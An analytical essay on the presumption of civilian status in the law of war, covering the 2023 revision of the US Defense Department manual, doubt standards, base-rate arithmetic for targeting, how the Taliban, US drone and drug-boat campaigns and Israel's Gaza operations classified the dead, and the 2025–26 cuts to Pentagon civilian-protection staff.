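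Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer who had criticised the ICRC's guidance in 2010, wrote in 2016 with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman that the denial of any presumption of civilian status was clearly mistaken. In March 2022 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee that she would review that position. In February 2023 Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Dick Durbin pressed for the presumption to be stated clearly.

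The department changed its position on 31 July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, which here include people who may be attacked. Krass called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* and added that it did not prevent troops from acting quickly.

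*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) quotes the manual's new text, which requires an attacker to have an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful. Speculation is not enough, and the manual gives the example of attacking someone merely because he is a man of military age. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify the target, such as checking lists of protected sites, rechecking previously approved targets and gathering more imagery. If they do all this and try to reduce the risk to civilians, they may attack "even if they have some doubt".

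The Protocol treats a person as a civilian whenever there is doubt about him, while the American manual presumes he is a civilian until there is information against him, and then lets an attacker act on that information despite some remaining doubt. Nasu and Watts complain that the manual goes further than the Protocol, because its presumption applies from the start and not only in cases of doubt. This matters little for a soldier in uniform, because the uniform rebuts the presumption immediately. When the indications conflict, as they do for the man with the spade, the manual gives the attacker more freedom than the words of the Protocol do.

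The change could have a larger effect on customary law. Contrary practice by states outside the Protocol had kept the presumption off the ICRC's 2005 list, and the most powerful of those states now accepts a version of it. A customary rule would also matter in wars against armed groups, where no treaty contains a doubt rule for people. Schmitt already regards Article 50(1) as customary law, as long as it is not read to mean that any doubt prevents an attack. Nasu and Watts think the question is unsettled.

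The 2023 text still appears to be in place in late 2026. The Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still referred the department's lawyers to the manual in August 2026, without naming an edition, and there is no sign of a later revision. The Pentagon separately revised its doctrine on how the armed forces select targets in April 2026. It has not published the new doctrine, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm.

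### What military lawyers disliked about the presumption

Schmitt welcomed the revision, although he conceded that the word "presumption" might make troops too cautious. Several of his colleagues opposed it.

Cox objects that the manual tells commanders to presume that a target is a civilian but not how certain they must be to overcome the presumption. Every military practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change, mostly for this reason. In his post in the series, Geoffrey Corn, a former tactical intelligence officer, compares the rule to the presumption of innocence, which a jury could do little with if the judge never explained what the prosecution had to prove.

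This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the old text also required commanders to decide in good faith that a target was lawful without specifying how sure they had to be. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, concludes that the evidence needed for an attack should be the same under both versions. The difference may be psychological, since someone who starts from "civilian" has to find reasons to change his mind. A 2019 handbook for the Army and Marine Corps had already told American troops to consider people civilians, as a matter of practice, when their status was in doubt.

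Cox also argues the presumption is unnecessary because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes attacking civilians a crime only if the attacker knows they are civilians. But a soldier can break the laws of war without being guilty of a crime under the Statute. If the law prohibited only attacks on people known to be civilians, an army would have an incentive to find out as little as possible before attacking.

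In Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, retired Air Force lawyer Charles Dunlap imagines a young sergeant who enters a hostile town and sees a crowd. She senses danger but has to start by presuming that the people are civilians. Dunlap worries that she may drop her guard and walk into an ambush, or hesitate even to point her rifle at them while she finds out more.

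Dunlap would rather the soldier in his example presumed nothing until she had some facts. Yet he agrees that she shouldn't shoot anyone on intuition alone, and the presumption requires little more of her than that. It restricts whom she may attack, but she can still take cover, order the crowd to stop and search people for weapons, because soldiers may take security measures against civilians. Dunlap's example shows why training should explain the presumption carefully, but it is a poor reason to abolish it.

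### "Substantial doubt", "reasonable belief" and "good faith"

Governments and courts have described the required certainty in several ways, and none of them gives a percentage. The phrases also measure different things.

The British wording, "substantial doubt", refers to how much uncertainty remains. If the drone crew have watched the man take a mine out of a bag, a small chance that it was a cooking pot does not protect him. If they have seen only the spade, it is hard to deny that the remaining doubt is substantial.

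An attacker has a "reasonable belief" when the evidence justifies his conclusion. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, which Schmitt quotes, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe" that he is a combatant. The tribunal judged this from the attacker's position, with the information he had, so a belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

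"Good faith" usually concerns the attacker's sincerity. Corn points out that a commander can honestly believe something that no reasonable commander would have believed on the same facts. That commander would comply with the new American manual if it required only honesty. But the manual also forbids speculation and mentions what is "reasonable" in the circumstances, so Voss reads it as requiring both honesty and reasonableness. This reading is more sensible, because a careless officer with strong convictions should not have more freedom to attack than a careful one.

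A mistaken drone strike in Kabul shows why it is not enough for an attacker to sincerely believe that its target is lawful. On 29 August 2021, American analysts followed a white car around the city for about eight hours, believing the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The strike that followed killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation and had been loading containers of water. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war but concluded that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake, because the analysts had read ordinary actions as support for what they already suspected.

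The 2023 manual mentions practices that reduce such biases, but only as precautions that go beyond what the law requires. William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, disagrees in his commentary on the revision. He argues that if an army knows that bias causes mistakes and knows how to reduce it, doing so is part of its legal duty to take feasible precautions. Dunlap replies in effect that mental shortcuts help soldiers to survive. Both can be right, because shortcuts that help a soldier under fire are of little use to an analyst who has eight hours.

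Boothby also notes that the manual's standard is "available" information, while he would require commanders to consider all that is "reasonably available". The difference matters if a commander could have asked for a second source and didn't. Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* (2023) adds that companies own and manage more and more of this information. An army may therefore have to decide whether it must buy satellite pictures that could clear a suspect.

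American forces have also used stricter-sounding phrases. Troops in Iraq carried a card that required "reasonable certainty", and the government's policy for counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty". Neither phrase had a numerical threshold. The 2023 manual expressly declines to set a "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and Voss doubts that anyone could set one before an operation, because what is reasonable depends heavily on the situation.

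Schmitt proposes a sliding scale. The more valuable the target would be if correctly identified, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept. He would discount that value for the chance that the identification is wrong, the weapon misses or the target's death doesn't have the desired effect. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, the standard also varies with the intelligence available, the urgency of the decision and the harm a mistake would cause.

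A sliding scale reasonably lets an army act on weaker evidence against a man who may be about to detonate a bomb than against a man who may once have carried messages. One weakness is that the same informant often tells the army both that someone belongs to an armed group and that he is one of its leaders. If both claims are lies, the target is a civilian with no military value, yet the army has accepted weaker evidence of who he is because it believed he was important.

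### Why a fairly accurate test can be wrong most of the time

An honest, careful attacker can still greatly overestimate the chance that a suspect is a fighter, usually because he forgets how few people are fighters.

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 200 are fighters. An intelligence service sorts them with a test based on phone records, movements and known associates. The test flags 90% of the fighters and clears 90% of everyone else.

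| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Cleared | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 people flagged are fighters, or 15.5%. An officer who hears that the test is "90% accurate" may wrongly assume that a flagged person is 90% likely to be a fighter. The actual share is much lower because fighters are so outnumbered that 10% of everyone else is more people than 90% of the fighters.

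Catching more fighters would hardly improve the test's accuracy in the flags it raises. Even if it flagged all 200 fighters, they would be only 17% of the people on the list. For nine in ten flags to be correct when the test catches 180 fighters, the service could wrongly flag no more than 20 of the 9,800 others. The test would therefore have to clear about 99.8% of them.

The same test's flags are right much more often where fighters are common. At a front-line position with 100 people, half of them fighters, it would flag 45 fighters and five others, so nine in ten flags would be right. An army that has tested a method near the front therefore can't assume it will work equally well in a city.

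The same reasoning applies to the manual's example of the man of military age. If 2,500 of the town's adults are men of military age, and all 200 fighters are among them, then a man in that group has an 8% chance of being a fighter. His age and sex are relevant because they raise the probability from 2%, but he is still very probably a civilian.

Further checks can quickly raise the share of fighters on the list. If the service applies a second test of the same accuracy to the 1,160 people flagged, 162 fighters and 98 others remain, so 62% of those on the list are fighters. A third test raises this to 94%, but the three tests together miss 54 of the 200 fighters.

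This calculation works only if the tests' errors are independent. A fighter's brother may phone him, visit his house and travel in his car for family reasons, so three tests based on those facts could all be wrong about the brother for the same reason. Watching what the brother does is more useful than another record of whom he knows. The arithmetic thus supports the legal duty to verify targets, and suggests that an army should look for a different kind of evidence before more of the same.

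### What a threshold reveals about the value of a life

An attacker who knew the exact probability that someone was a fighter would still have to decide whether it was high enough to attack. A simple formula from decision theory can show what his decision implies.

Let p be the probability that the person is a fighter, L1 the harm of killing a civilian and L2 the harm of sparing a fighter. The expected harm is (1 − p) × L1 if the attacker shoots and p × L2 if he does not. Shooting has the lower expected harm only when p is greater than L1/(L1 + L2).

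The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 90% if killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula is most useful for working backwards from a decision to the values it implies. Suppose a commander approves attacks on everyone the test in the town has flagged because he considers the test good enough. Each target has a 15.5% chance of being a fighter, so his decision is consistent with minimising harm only if he thinks that sparing one fighter is at least 5.4 times as bad as killing one civilian. The decision implies that judgement even if he has never thought about it in those terms and would perhaps be horrified to hear it.

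This threshold is not a legal rule. No treaty, manual or court tells an attacker to calculate it, and Voss says commanders can't in practice attach numbers to these values. The formula can also permit unlawful attacks. If an attacker claimed that sparing a particular fighter would be 99 times as bad as killing a civilian, the formula would let him shoot at anyone with more than a 1% chance of being that fighter. That attack would fail the test in *Galić*, since nobody could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant.

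The formula also assumes that the attacker has only two choices, but he can often wait, send someone to look or arrest the suspect. If the drone crew can safely watch the man with the spade for another ten minutes, L2, the harm of not shooting now, is only the harm of a ten-minute delay. That harm is very small, so the crew would have to be almost certain that he is not a civilian before shooting him at once.

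## What has happened when warring parties used definitions of their own?

An attacker can know who a person is and still get that person's status wrong if its definition of a civilian is narrower than the law's. In May 2016, a Taliban suicide bomber struck a minibus full of court employees in Kabul. The bomber knew who the passengers were, but the Taliban, which claimed the attack, did not accept that people who worked for the government's courts were civilians.

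A warring party seldom sets out its own definition in a legal document, so outsiders have to piece it together from public statements, orders to troops and the way the party counts the dead. The count matters even though it comes after the attack, because an army that records dead civilians as fighters hides its mistakes from its own commanders as well as from the public.

### Afghanistan: the Taliban and the United Nations

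In a public statement in 2012, the Taliban defined civilians as people in no way involved in the fighting, such as old men, women, children and ordinary people leading ordinary lives. They excluded the police, armed guards on foreign supply convoys, pro-government militias and important officials who supported the foreign presence. When they announced that year's spring offensive, the targets they named also included members of parliament and the High Peace Council, which the government had set up to negotiate with them.

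Some of these exclusions were reasonable. Much of the Afghan police fought the insurgency as light infantry, and the militias existed to fight it. But a member of parliament who votes for a war does not take a direct part in hostilities.

The Taliban based their definition on Islamic law and on their claim to be Afghanistan's rightful government, not on the Geneva Conventions. Classical Muslim jurists generally protected women, children, old men and monks because they do not fight, and the Taliban's examples of civilians were in line with this. More contentiously, the Taliban treated work for the government as involvement in the war, arguing that officials were prolonging a foreign occupation.

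In both Dari and Pashto, the usual word for a civilian is *mulki*, which also means "civil" in "civil service". A ministry clerk is therefore *mulki* in both senses, so the Taliban needed an argument for not counting such people as civilians.

The Taliban did not count judges, prosecutors, government employees and at times teachers and journalists as civilians. In their 2006 code of conduct, they told commanders to warn teachers who worked for the government, then beat them, and finally kill those who went on teaching against Islam. Later editions dropped that order. In October 2015 the Taliban declared the television channels Tolo and 1TV military objectives because of their reporting on the fighting in Kunduz. Three months later a suicide bomber killed seven of Tolo's staff in a minibus.

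The main objector was the United Nations Assistance Mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), which began documenting civilian casualties systematically in 2009. Its *Afghanistan Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict Annual Report 2020* (2021) followed the ICRC's definition, under which anyone who supports a party "politically, financially or otherwise" but has no continuous combat function remains a civilian. This definition protected both the government's judges and the Taliban's tax collectors, so it was hard to dismiss as a rule designed for one side.

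UNAMA found that the warring parties used a narrower definition of civilian "both in policy and in practice". It said this exposed more people to attack and distorted the parties' precautions and proportionality assessments. The narrower definition also helped explain why the parties consistently reported fewer civilian casualties from their own operations than UNAMA did.

The Taliban disputed the mission's figures as well as its definition. In July 2019 they rejected its finding that they had caused 38% of civilian casualties. Pajhwok Afghan News' *Taliban partially reject UN civilian casualties report* (2019) reports their reply that they had a commission to prevent civilian casualties and that their fighters never attacked civilians intentionally. They were happier with the mission's findings on American air strikes and night raids, but complained that it gave too little detail. Their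 denial of intentional attacks depends on whom they count as a civilian, since a group that does not regard a court clerk as one can bomb his bus and still sincerely say that it never aims at civilians.

UNAMA's method tended to undercount, because it required "clear and convincing" evidence from at least three different types of independent source and left out people whose civilian status the mission could not establish. Even so, the mission counted more than 40,000 civilians killed and over 77,000 injured between January 2009 and the Taliban's return to power in August 2021, according to KabulNow's *UNAMA* (2026). Of those deaths, 1,659 were in the first half of 2021, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan* (2021). Many victims of the Taliban's roadside bombs were travellers and passers-by, who counted as civilians even under the Taliban's own definition. Adopting the UN's definition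 would have saved some people, but to spare travellers and passers-by the Taliban would also have had to change their weapons.

The mission later had a similar argument with the United States. In May 2019 American aircraft bombed dozens of alleged drug laboratories in western Afghanistan. The US military said the Taliban owned and ran them and that everyone inside was a Taliban combatant. UNAMA verified 30 civilian deaths and replied that people who make drugs are civilians even if the profits pay for an insurgency. Six years later the United States made a much broader claim about drug traffickers at sea.

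### American drone strikes: men of military age

In *Secret "Kill List" Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (May 2012), the New York Times reporters Jo Becker and Scott Shane described how the US government counted the people its drones had killed. Several officials told them that the method in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved after his death that he was innocent. The strikes took place mainly in Pakistan's tribal areas, where the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the campaign in secret.

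The government's general legal claim was that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, which Congress had authorised in 2001. That claim concerned organisations, and no administration has published a legal argument that a man's age and location make him a member of one. Officials defended the count to the reporters as common sense, saying that people found with a senior al-Qaeda operative were probably up to no good. One said that innocent neighbours don't hitch rides in trucks full of guns and bombs heading for the border.

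An adult man's presence in a truck full of weapons is much better evidence that he is a fighter than his age and sex alone. But a "strike zone" also includes houses, markets and roads, and a militant commander has brothers, drivers and guests. Most of them are adult men, and they are near him for reasons unrelated to fighting.

On 17 March 2011, American drones fired on a gathering of about forty men at Datta Khel in North Waziristan. Local people said that tribal elders had met there to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, and the head of Pakistan's army condemned the attack. American officials insisted that the dead were militants. In June, John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, claimed that the strikes had not caused a single collateral death for nearly a year, which depended on counting everyone killed at Datta Khel as a militant.

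Suppose a strike kills two women, a child and ten men, four of whom were fighters. Nine of the thirteen dead, or 69%, are civilians. Under the method that Becker and Shane described, an official with no further information would record ten combatants and three civilians, a civilian share of 23%. If the strike had killed only the ten men, he would record no civilian deaths, even if none of them was a fighter.

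The exception for posthumous proof of innocence could correct little of this, because somebody would have had to identify the dead, interview their families and persuade the CIA. American investigators had little access to the tribal areas, and the government did not officially acknowledge the campaign, so relatives had nobody to send evidence to. The method also reversed the doubt rule in Additional Protocol I, although that rule governs whom an army may attack and not how it counts the dead.

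UNAMA handled the same problem better in Afghanistan. It examined the facts of each case, without presuming that men of fighting age were either fighters or civilians, and left people out of its statistics when it had too few facts to classify them. Readers knew that some deaths were missing from UNAMA's figures, but they could not tell how many of the "combatants" in the American figures were merely unidentified men.

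Some of the objections came from inside the government. One official told the New York Times that the method amounted to guilt by association and produced deceptive estimates. Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe civilian deaths could be as low as the administration claimed. Some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria for attacking unidentified men based on their behaviour were too loose, because men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers.

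A year later, in May 2013, the White House responded in a footnote to a summary of its policy on counterterrorism strikes. It denied that all military-aged males near a target were deemed combatants, and added that such men "may be treated as non-combatants". The footnote doesn't explain what evidence led officials to count an unidentified man as a combatant, and "may" allows them to treat him as a non-combatant but doesn't require it.

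In July 2016 the US government published death totals for the first time. It counted between 64 and 116 non-combatants and between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants killed in 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015. It acknowledged that private organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. The government argued that it had intelligence unavailable to outsiders, which is true, but it did not list the strikes or the dead, so outsiders could not check how it had classified those killed. In 2019 President Trump revoked the order that required such figures every year.

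Becker and Shane described a way of counting deaths, and their account does not prove that officers used the same assumption to choose targets. But the counting can still affect those choices. Before a strike, an officer has to estimate how many civilians it will kill, and he will naturally look at earlier strikes of the same type. If the records list nearly every man killed as a combatant, the next strike will look safer for civilians than it is.

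### Alleged drug boats: an armed conflict declared by one side

Since 2 September 2025 the United States has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Officials publicly call the people on board "narco-terrorists". About a month after the first strike, the administration sent Congress a notice that called them "unlawful combatants" to justify killing them. The United States had earlier used that term to justify detaining people without the protection of the Geneva Conventions.

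The label applies to everyone aboard a boat. On 5 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the strikes under a directive President Trump had signed on 25 July, according to Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York. The order reportedly did not require the military to positively identify any individual before an attack. Senator Tim Kaine has said that congressional briefings did not list the presence of drugs among the targeting criteria, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*.

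The US administration justifies the strikes by saying that the country is in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels and that the strikes are lawful self-defence. It has also designated several cartels as foreign terrorist organisations but, as The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) notes, that is a label in American law that allows sanctions. The designation does not show that a group is fighting a war, or that a man in a boat belongs to the group.

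The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the full legal argument in a secret opinion issued on 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. The rest of the executive branch normally treats the office's opinions as binding. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, one of the groups suing for the opinion's release, the office reportedly defends the strikes as lawful acts in an armed conflict with unspecified cartels and claims to shield those who carry them out from prosecution (Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians'*).

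A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and brought the death toll from US strikes on suspected drug traffickers to at least 246, according to an Associated Press count cited in NDTV Profit's *US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking' Vessel In Caribbean, Six Killed* (2026). Human Rights Watch had counted at least 221 deaths by August. The strikes have become less frequent, falling from 19 in the second quarter of 2026 to four in the third, according to an inspector general's figures in Fakti.bg's *US kills six suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean Sea* (2026).

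The government has published little about who the dead were. It usually releases a short video of the explosion, without names or evidence of the cargo. Relatives and reporters have identified some of the dead as fishermen or as people with little involvement in trafficking. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one attack have sued the United States, as have relatives of two men from Trinidad and Tobago who died in another.

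Many critics argue that the government has misclassified civilians, but their more basic objection is that there is no armed conflict at all. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its *Tadić* decision of 1995 that a non-international armed conflict requires protracted armed violence between a government and an organised armed group. Lawyers therefore look at how intense the fighting is and how well organised the group is. Before September 2025 the cartels were not fighting American forces on anything like that scale. Selling someone a dangerous drug is not an armed attack on his country, even though overdoses have killed a great many Americans.

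If there is no armed conflict, humanitarian law does not apply, and a government can't attack even a heavily armed cartel member merely because he belongs to the cartel. Human rights law and ordinary criminal law apply instead, and they allow officers to kill only when it is necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. The US Coast Guard had followed that approach for decades by stopping boats, seizing the drugs and arresting the crews. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) describes the strikes as an unlawful expansion of military force into a law enforcement mission.

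This objection makes the word "civilian" less useful than it seems. Outside an armed conflict, everyone has the same protection, so the law does not divide people into civilians and fighters. A campaigner who calls the dead "civilians" invites the reply that they were combatants, and the argument then moves to each man's role in a cartel. Those roles can matter only if the administration first establishes that there is a war.

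Some cartels have military weapons and a clear chain of command, and a few have fought Latin American armies hard enough that they may be in an armed conflict with those governments. This is probably the administration's best argument. But it would still have to show that the United States was a party to that conflict, and that the crew of a particular boat belonged to the armed part of that cartel. Even then, most crews would be hard to classify as fighters. A smuggler who earns money for an armed group is like a fundraiser, and even the Pentagon's manual does not treat fundraising alone as grounds for attack.

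The administration has not applied its theory consistently. When two men survived a strike in October 2025, the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador, although a government at war would normally detain captured enemy fighters. Ecuador released its citizen for lack of evidence. The following month the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, reportedly told lawmakers that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's power to wage war without Congress, because the people on the boats could not endanger American troops. That statute and the law of war can define their terms differently, but it is odd to claim to be at war with an enemy that cannot fight back.

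The first attack killed eleven people, two of whom survived the first missile and died in a second strike. A source told CBS News that the two were trying to climb back onto the boat, allegedly to salvage drugs (*4 killed in latest strike on alleged drug boat off Latin America*, 2025). The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people, including enemy sailors, who commit no hostile act. If the account is accurate, the second strike was unlawful even if the administration is right about everything else.

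The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the secret opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October 2025, and then sued. On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy because the Defense Department had adopted the opinion as its "working law" for the strikes. An agency may not keep the law it applies secret by treating it as confidential advice. He accepted that the opinion might still be privileged as advice to the president, unless the government had circulated it beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes, so he ordered the government to name everyone who had seen it.

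The government asked the judge to withdraw that order, arguing that circulation within the executive branch could never end the privilege. On 27 October he called its arguments "baseless" and refused. CBS News reported in *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* (2026) that he was still weighing the presidential privilege claim. The ACLU's lawsuit can make the government's reasoning public, but it cannot stop the strikes, because the judge is deciding only whether the government must release the opinion.

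Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on human rights and counterterrorism, concluded in September 2026 that the strikes "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity". In late 2026, the House of Representatives was moving towards a vote on impeaching Hegseth, and one of the articles of impeachment concerned the boats, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own*.

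### Gaza: named fighters and "terrorists"

Unlike the boat strikes, the war in Gaza is clearly an armed conflict, and Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad clearly have armed wings. The dispute is about how many of the dead belonged to those wings.

Israel has used at least two definitions in practice. One relies on an intelligence database of people whom the army considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The database contains 47,653 names and, according to the army's sources, is based on documents captured from the groups. The other, looser definition comes from troops in the field, who reported the people they had killed as "terrorists" without necessarily knowing their names.

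The database has a recognisable legal basis. In its report on the 2014 Gaza war, the Israeli government argued that an army may attack members of an organised armed group at any time because of their membership. That position is closer to the American one than to the Israeli Supreme Court's judgment of 2006. There is no comparable basis for recording an unidentified dead man as a terrorist because he was in an area where troops were fighting.

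The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, working with the Guardian, obtained figures from the database as of May 2025 and published them that August in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. In May, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of the fighters listed in it, counting 7,330 deaths as certain and 1,570 as probable. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, without separating fighters from civilians.

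The 83% figure comes from subtracting the 8,900 fighters from the 53,000 dead, which leaves 44,100 people, or 83.2% of the total. Subtracting only the fighters whose deaths are certain raises the share to 86.2%. The calculation assumes that every listed fighter who died is also in the ministry's count, and it treats everyone not on the army's list of dead fighters as a civilian.

The second assumption is weaker. According to the investigation's intelligence sources, the database omits members whose bodies the army could not identify by name, people who fought without formally belonging to either group, and Hamas politicians whom Israel regards as targets. An unidentified member of the military wing should be counted as a fighter. But it is correct to leave out a mayor with no combat role or a man who fought for one afternoon, because both are civilians under the ICRC's test, although the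 second man was a lawful target while he was fighting.

American intelligence estimates that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war, and captured lists could easily miss these recruits also. If they died at the same rate as the people on the list, about 19%, they would add about 2,800 fighters to the dead and lower the civilian share to 78%. The table shows how the civilian share changes with other counts of dead fighters, out of the same 53,000 deaths.

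| Fighters killed | Where the number comes from | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,000 | Army's Southern Command, late 2024, without names | 68% |
| 20,000 | Army chief Herzi Halevi, January 2025 | 62% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli research centre, June 2025 | 57% |

None of these numbers supports Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's claim in 2024 that about one civilian had died for every fighter. At that ratio, 26,500 of the 53,000 dead would have been fighters, almost three times as many as the army could name. Even at two civilians per fighter, the dead would have included about 17,700 fighters, twice as many as the database listed.

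The army's public totals were also erratic. It claimed 13,000 dead fighters in February 2024 and 12,000 a week later, then 17,000 in August and 14,000 in October. A running count of deaths can fall only if someone removed names from it or never had names for all the dead. A security source said the army had at first relied on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed, and only later checked people one by one.

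Field reports suggest why the earlier method produced such high numbers. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops in Gaza said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." +972 Magazine and Local Call found that a battalion in Rafah had recorded as terrorists about 100 people it had killed, although one of its officers said only two had been armed. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz investigated another division's claim to have killed 200 terrorists in the Netzarim Corridor, a strip the army controlled across the middle of Gaza. Only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives.

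Much of this evidence comes from anonymous soldiers, and an unarmed person may still be a fighter who has dropped his rifle or is asleep. The 190 people in Netzarim whom nobody could link to Hamas may have included some members. But the army had recorded all of them as terrorists before anyone had checked, much like the American count of military-age men. Commanders also had an incentive to record the dead as fighters. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, circulated a daily chart of fighters killed, and the retired general Itzhak Brik said that commanders lied about their numbers because the army measured success by them.

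The army changed its answer to the investigation. Its first statement, in late July 2025, described how it counted dead fighters and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its reply. It called the figures incorrect and said they did not reflect the data in its systems, but it did not provide correct figures. It had already confirmed that the database existed. Without better figures from the army, the 8,900 is good evidence of how many dead fighters it could identify by name, but weaker evidence of how many it had killed.

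Estimates of the total number of deaths have also changed. The Gaza Mortality Survey, led by the economist Michael Spagat, interviewed a sample of households and estimated about 75,000 violent deaths by early January 2025, when the ministry had recorded about 46,000. In January 2026 Israeli media reported that the army accepted the ministry's total, which by then was around 70,000. The army was claiming about 22,000 dead fighters. Even if all 22,000 were fighters, civilians would be 69% of the dead.

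The survey can also be used to check Netanyahu's claim of a one-to-one ratio without relying on anyone's list of fighters. Women, children and people over 64 made up about 56% of the violent deaths it estimated, and very few of them can have been fighters. The remaining 44% were men aged 18 to 64. The ratio comes close to one-to-one only if every one of those men is counted as a fighter, as in the method the United States used in Pakistan.

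## Who can overrule a party's decision, and when?

The United Nations could publish its own count of civilian deaths in Afghanistan but could not make the Taliban or the United States adopt it. Most of the people who can stop a mistaken attack before it happens work for the attacker. Judges are more independent, but they usually become involved after a capture or a death, and most attacks never reach a court.

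### Before and during the attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The attack must be called off if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Suppose an analyst mistakes a man for a mortar gunner and proposes a strike, a military lawyer advises on the evidence, and a commander approves the strike. The pilot must still break it off if she sees that the "mortar" is a drainpipe.

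Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but it does not give the advisers a veto. If a commander ignores their advice against an attack, only someone with authority over the commander can forbid it.

Internal reviewers also apply their own side's definition of a civilian, so they can catch mistakes in applying it but rarely correct the definition itself. An American lawyer should object if an analyst has mistaken a farmer for a fighter. He has less reason to object to a strike on an armed group's cook, because the Pentagon's manual allows troops to treat some cooks as members of the group.

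In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to add specialists in civilian harm to this process. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research and training. Hunke, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, says staff also worked at every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations. Some of them acted as a "red team", which argues against a proposed strike and looks for signs that the planners have the wrong target. A red team might have helped before the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021.

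### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, soon asked the combatant commands how far he should cut the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commanders chose the mildest option, a 65% cut in staff, and two rejected every option. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

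Hegseth cut much more deeply than any of them had recommended. Staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command was left with one person, down from 16 or ten, depending on the account. The Civilian Protection Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

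Other internal checks weakened at the same time. Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers (The Intercept, 2026). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former officials who said the administration had also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of targets.

In a report of 13 May, the Pentagon's own watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September 2025 it had not fully achieved any of them. Some problems predated the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for the plan's 133 actions until December 2024, in the last year of the schedule.

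In February 2025, the Army secretary and the acting policy chief each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing parts of the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal, but the department acted as if he had approved them. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025.

Laws passed by Congress still require the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre. The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own policy and recommended a plan to ensure that it did. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the plan was necessary, so the recommendation remained unresolved. An inspector general can expose a breach of the law but can't order the department to rehire anyone.

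The Trump administration had suddenly dismissed the previous inspector general. Just Security reports that his successor's actions and earlier ties to the administration have raised concerns about the office's independence. A former head of harm assessment at the centre called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). If the office did soften its findings, the programme is in a worse state than the report describes.

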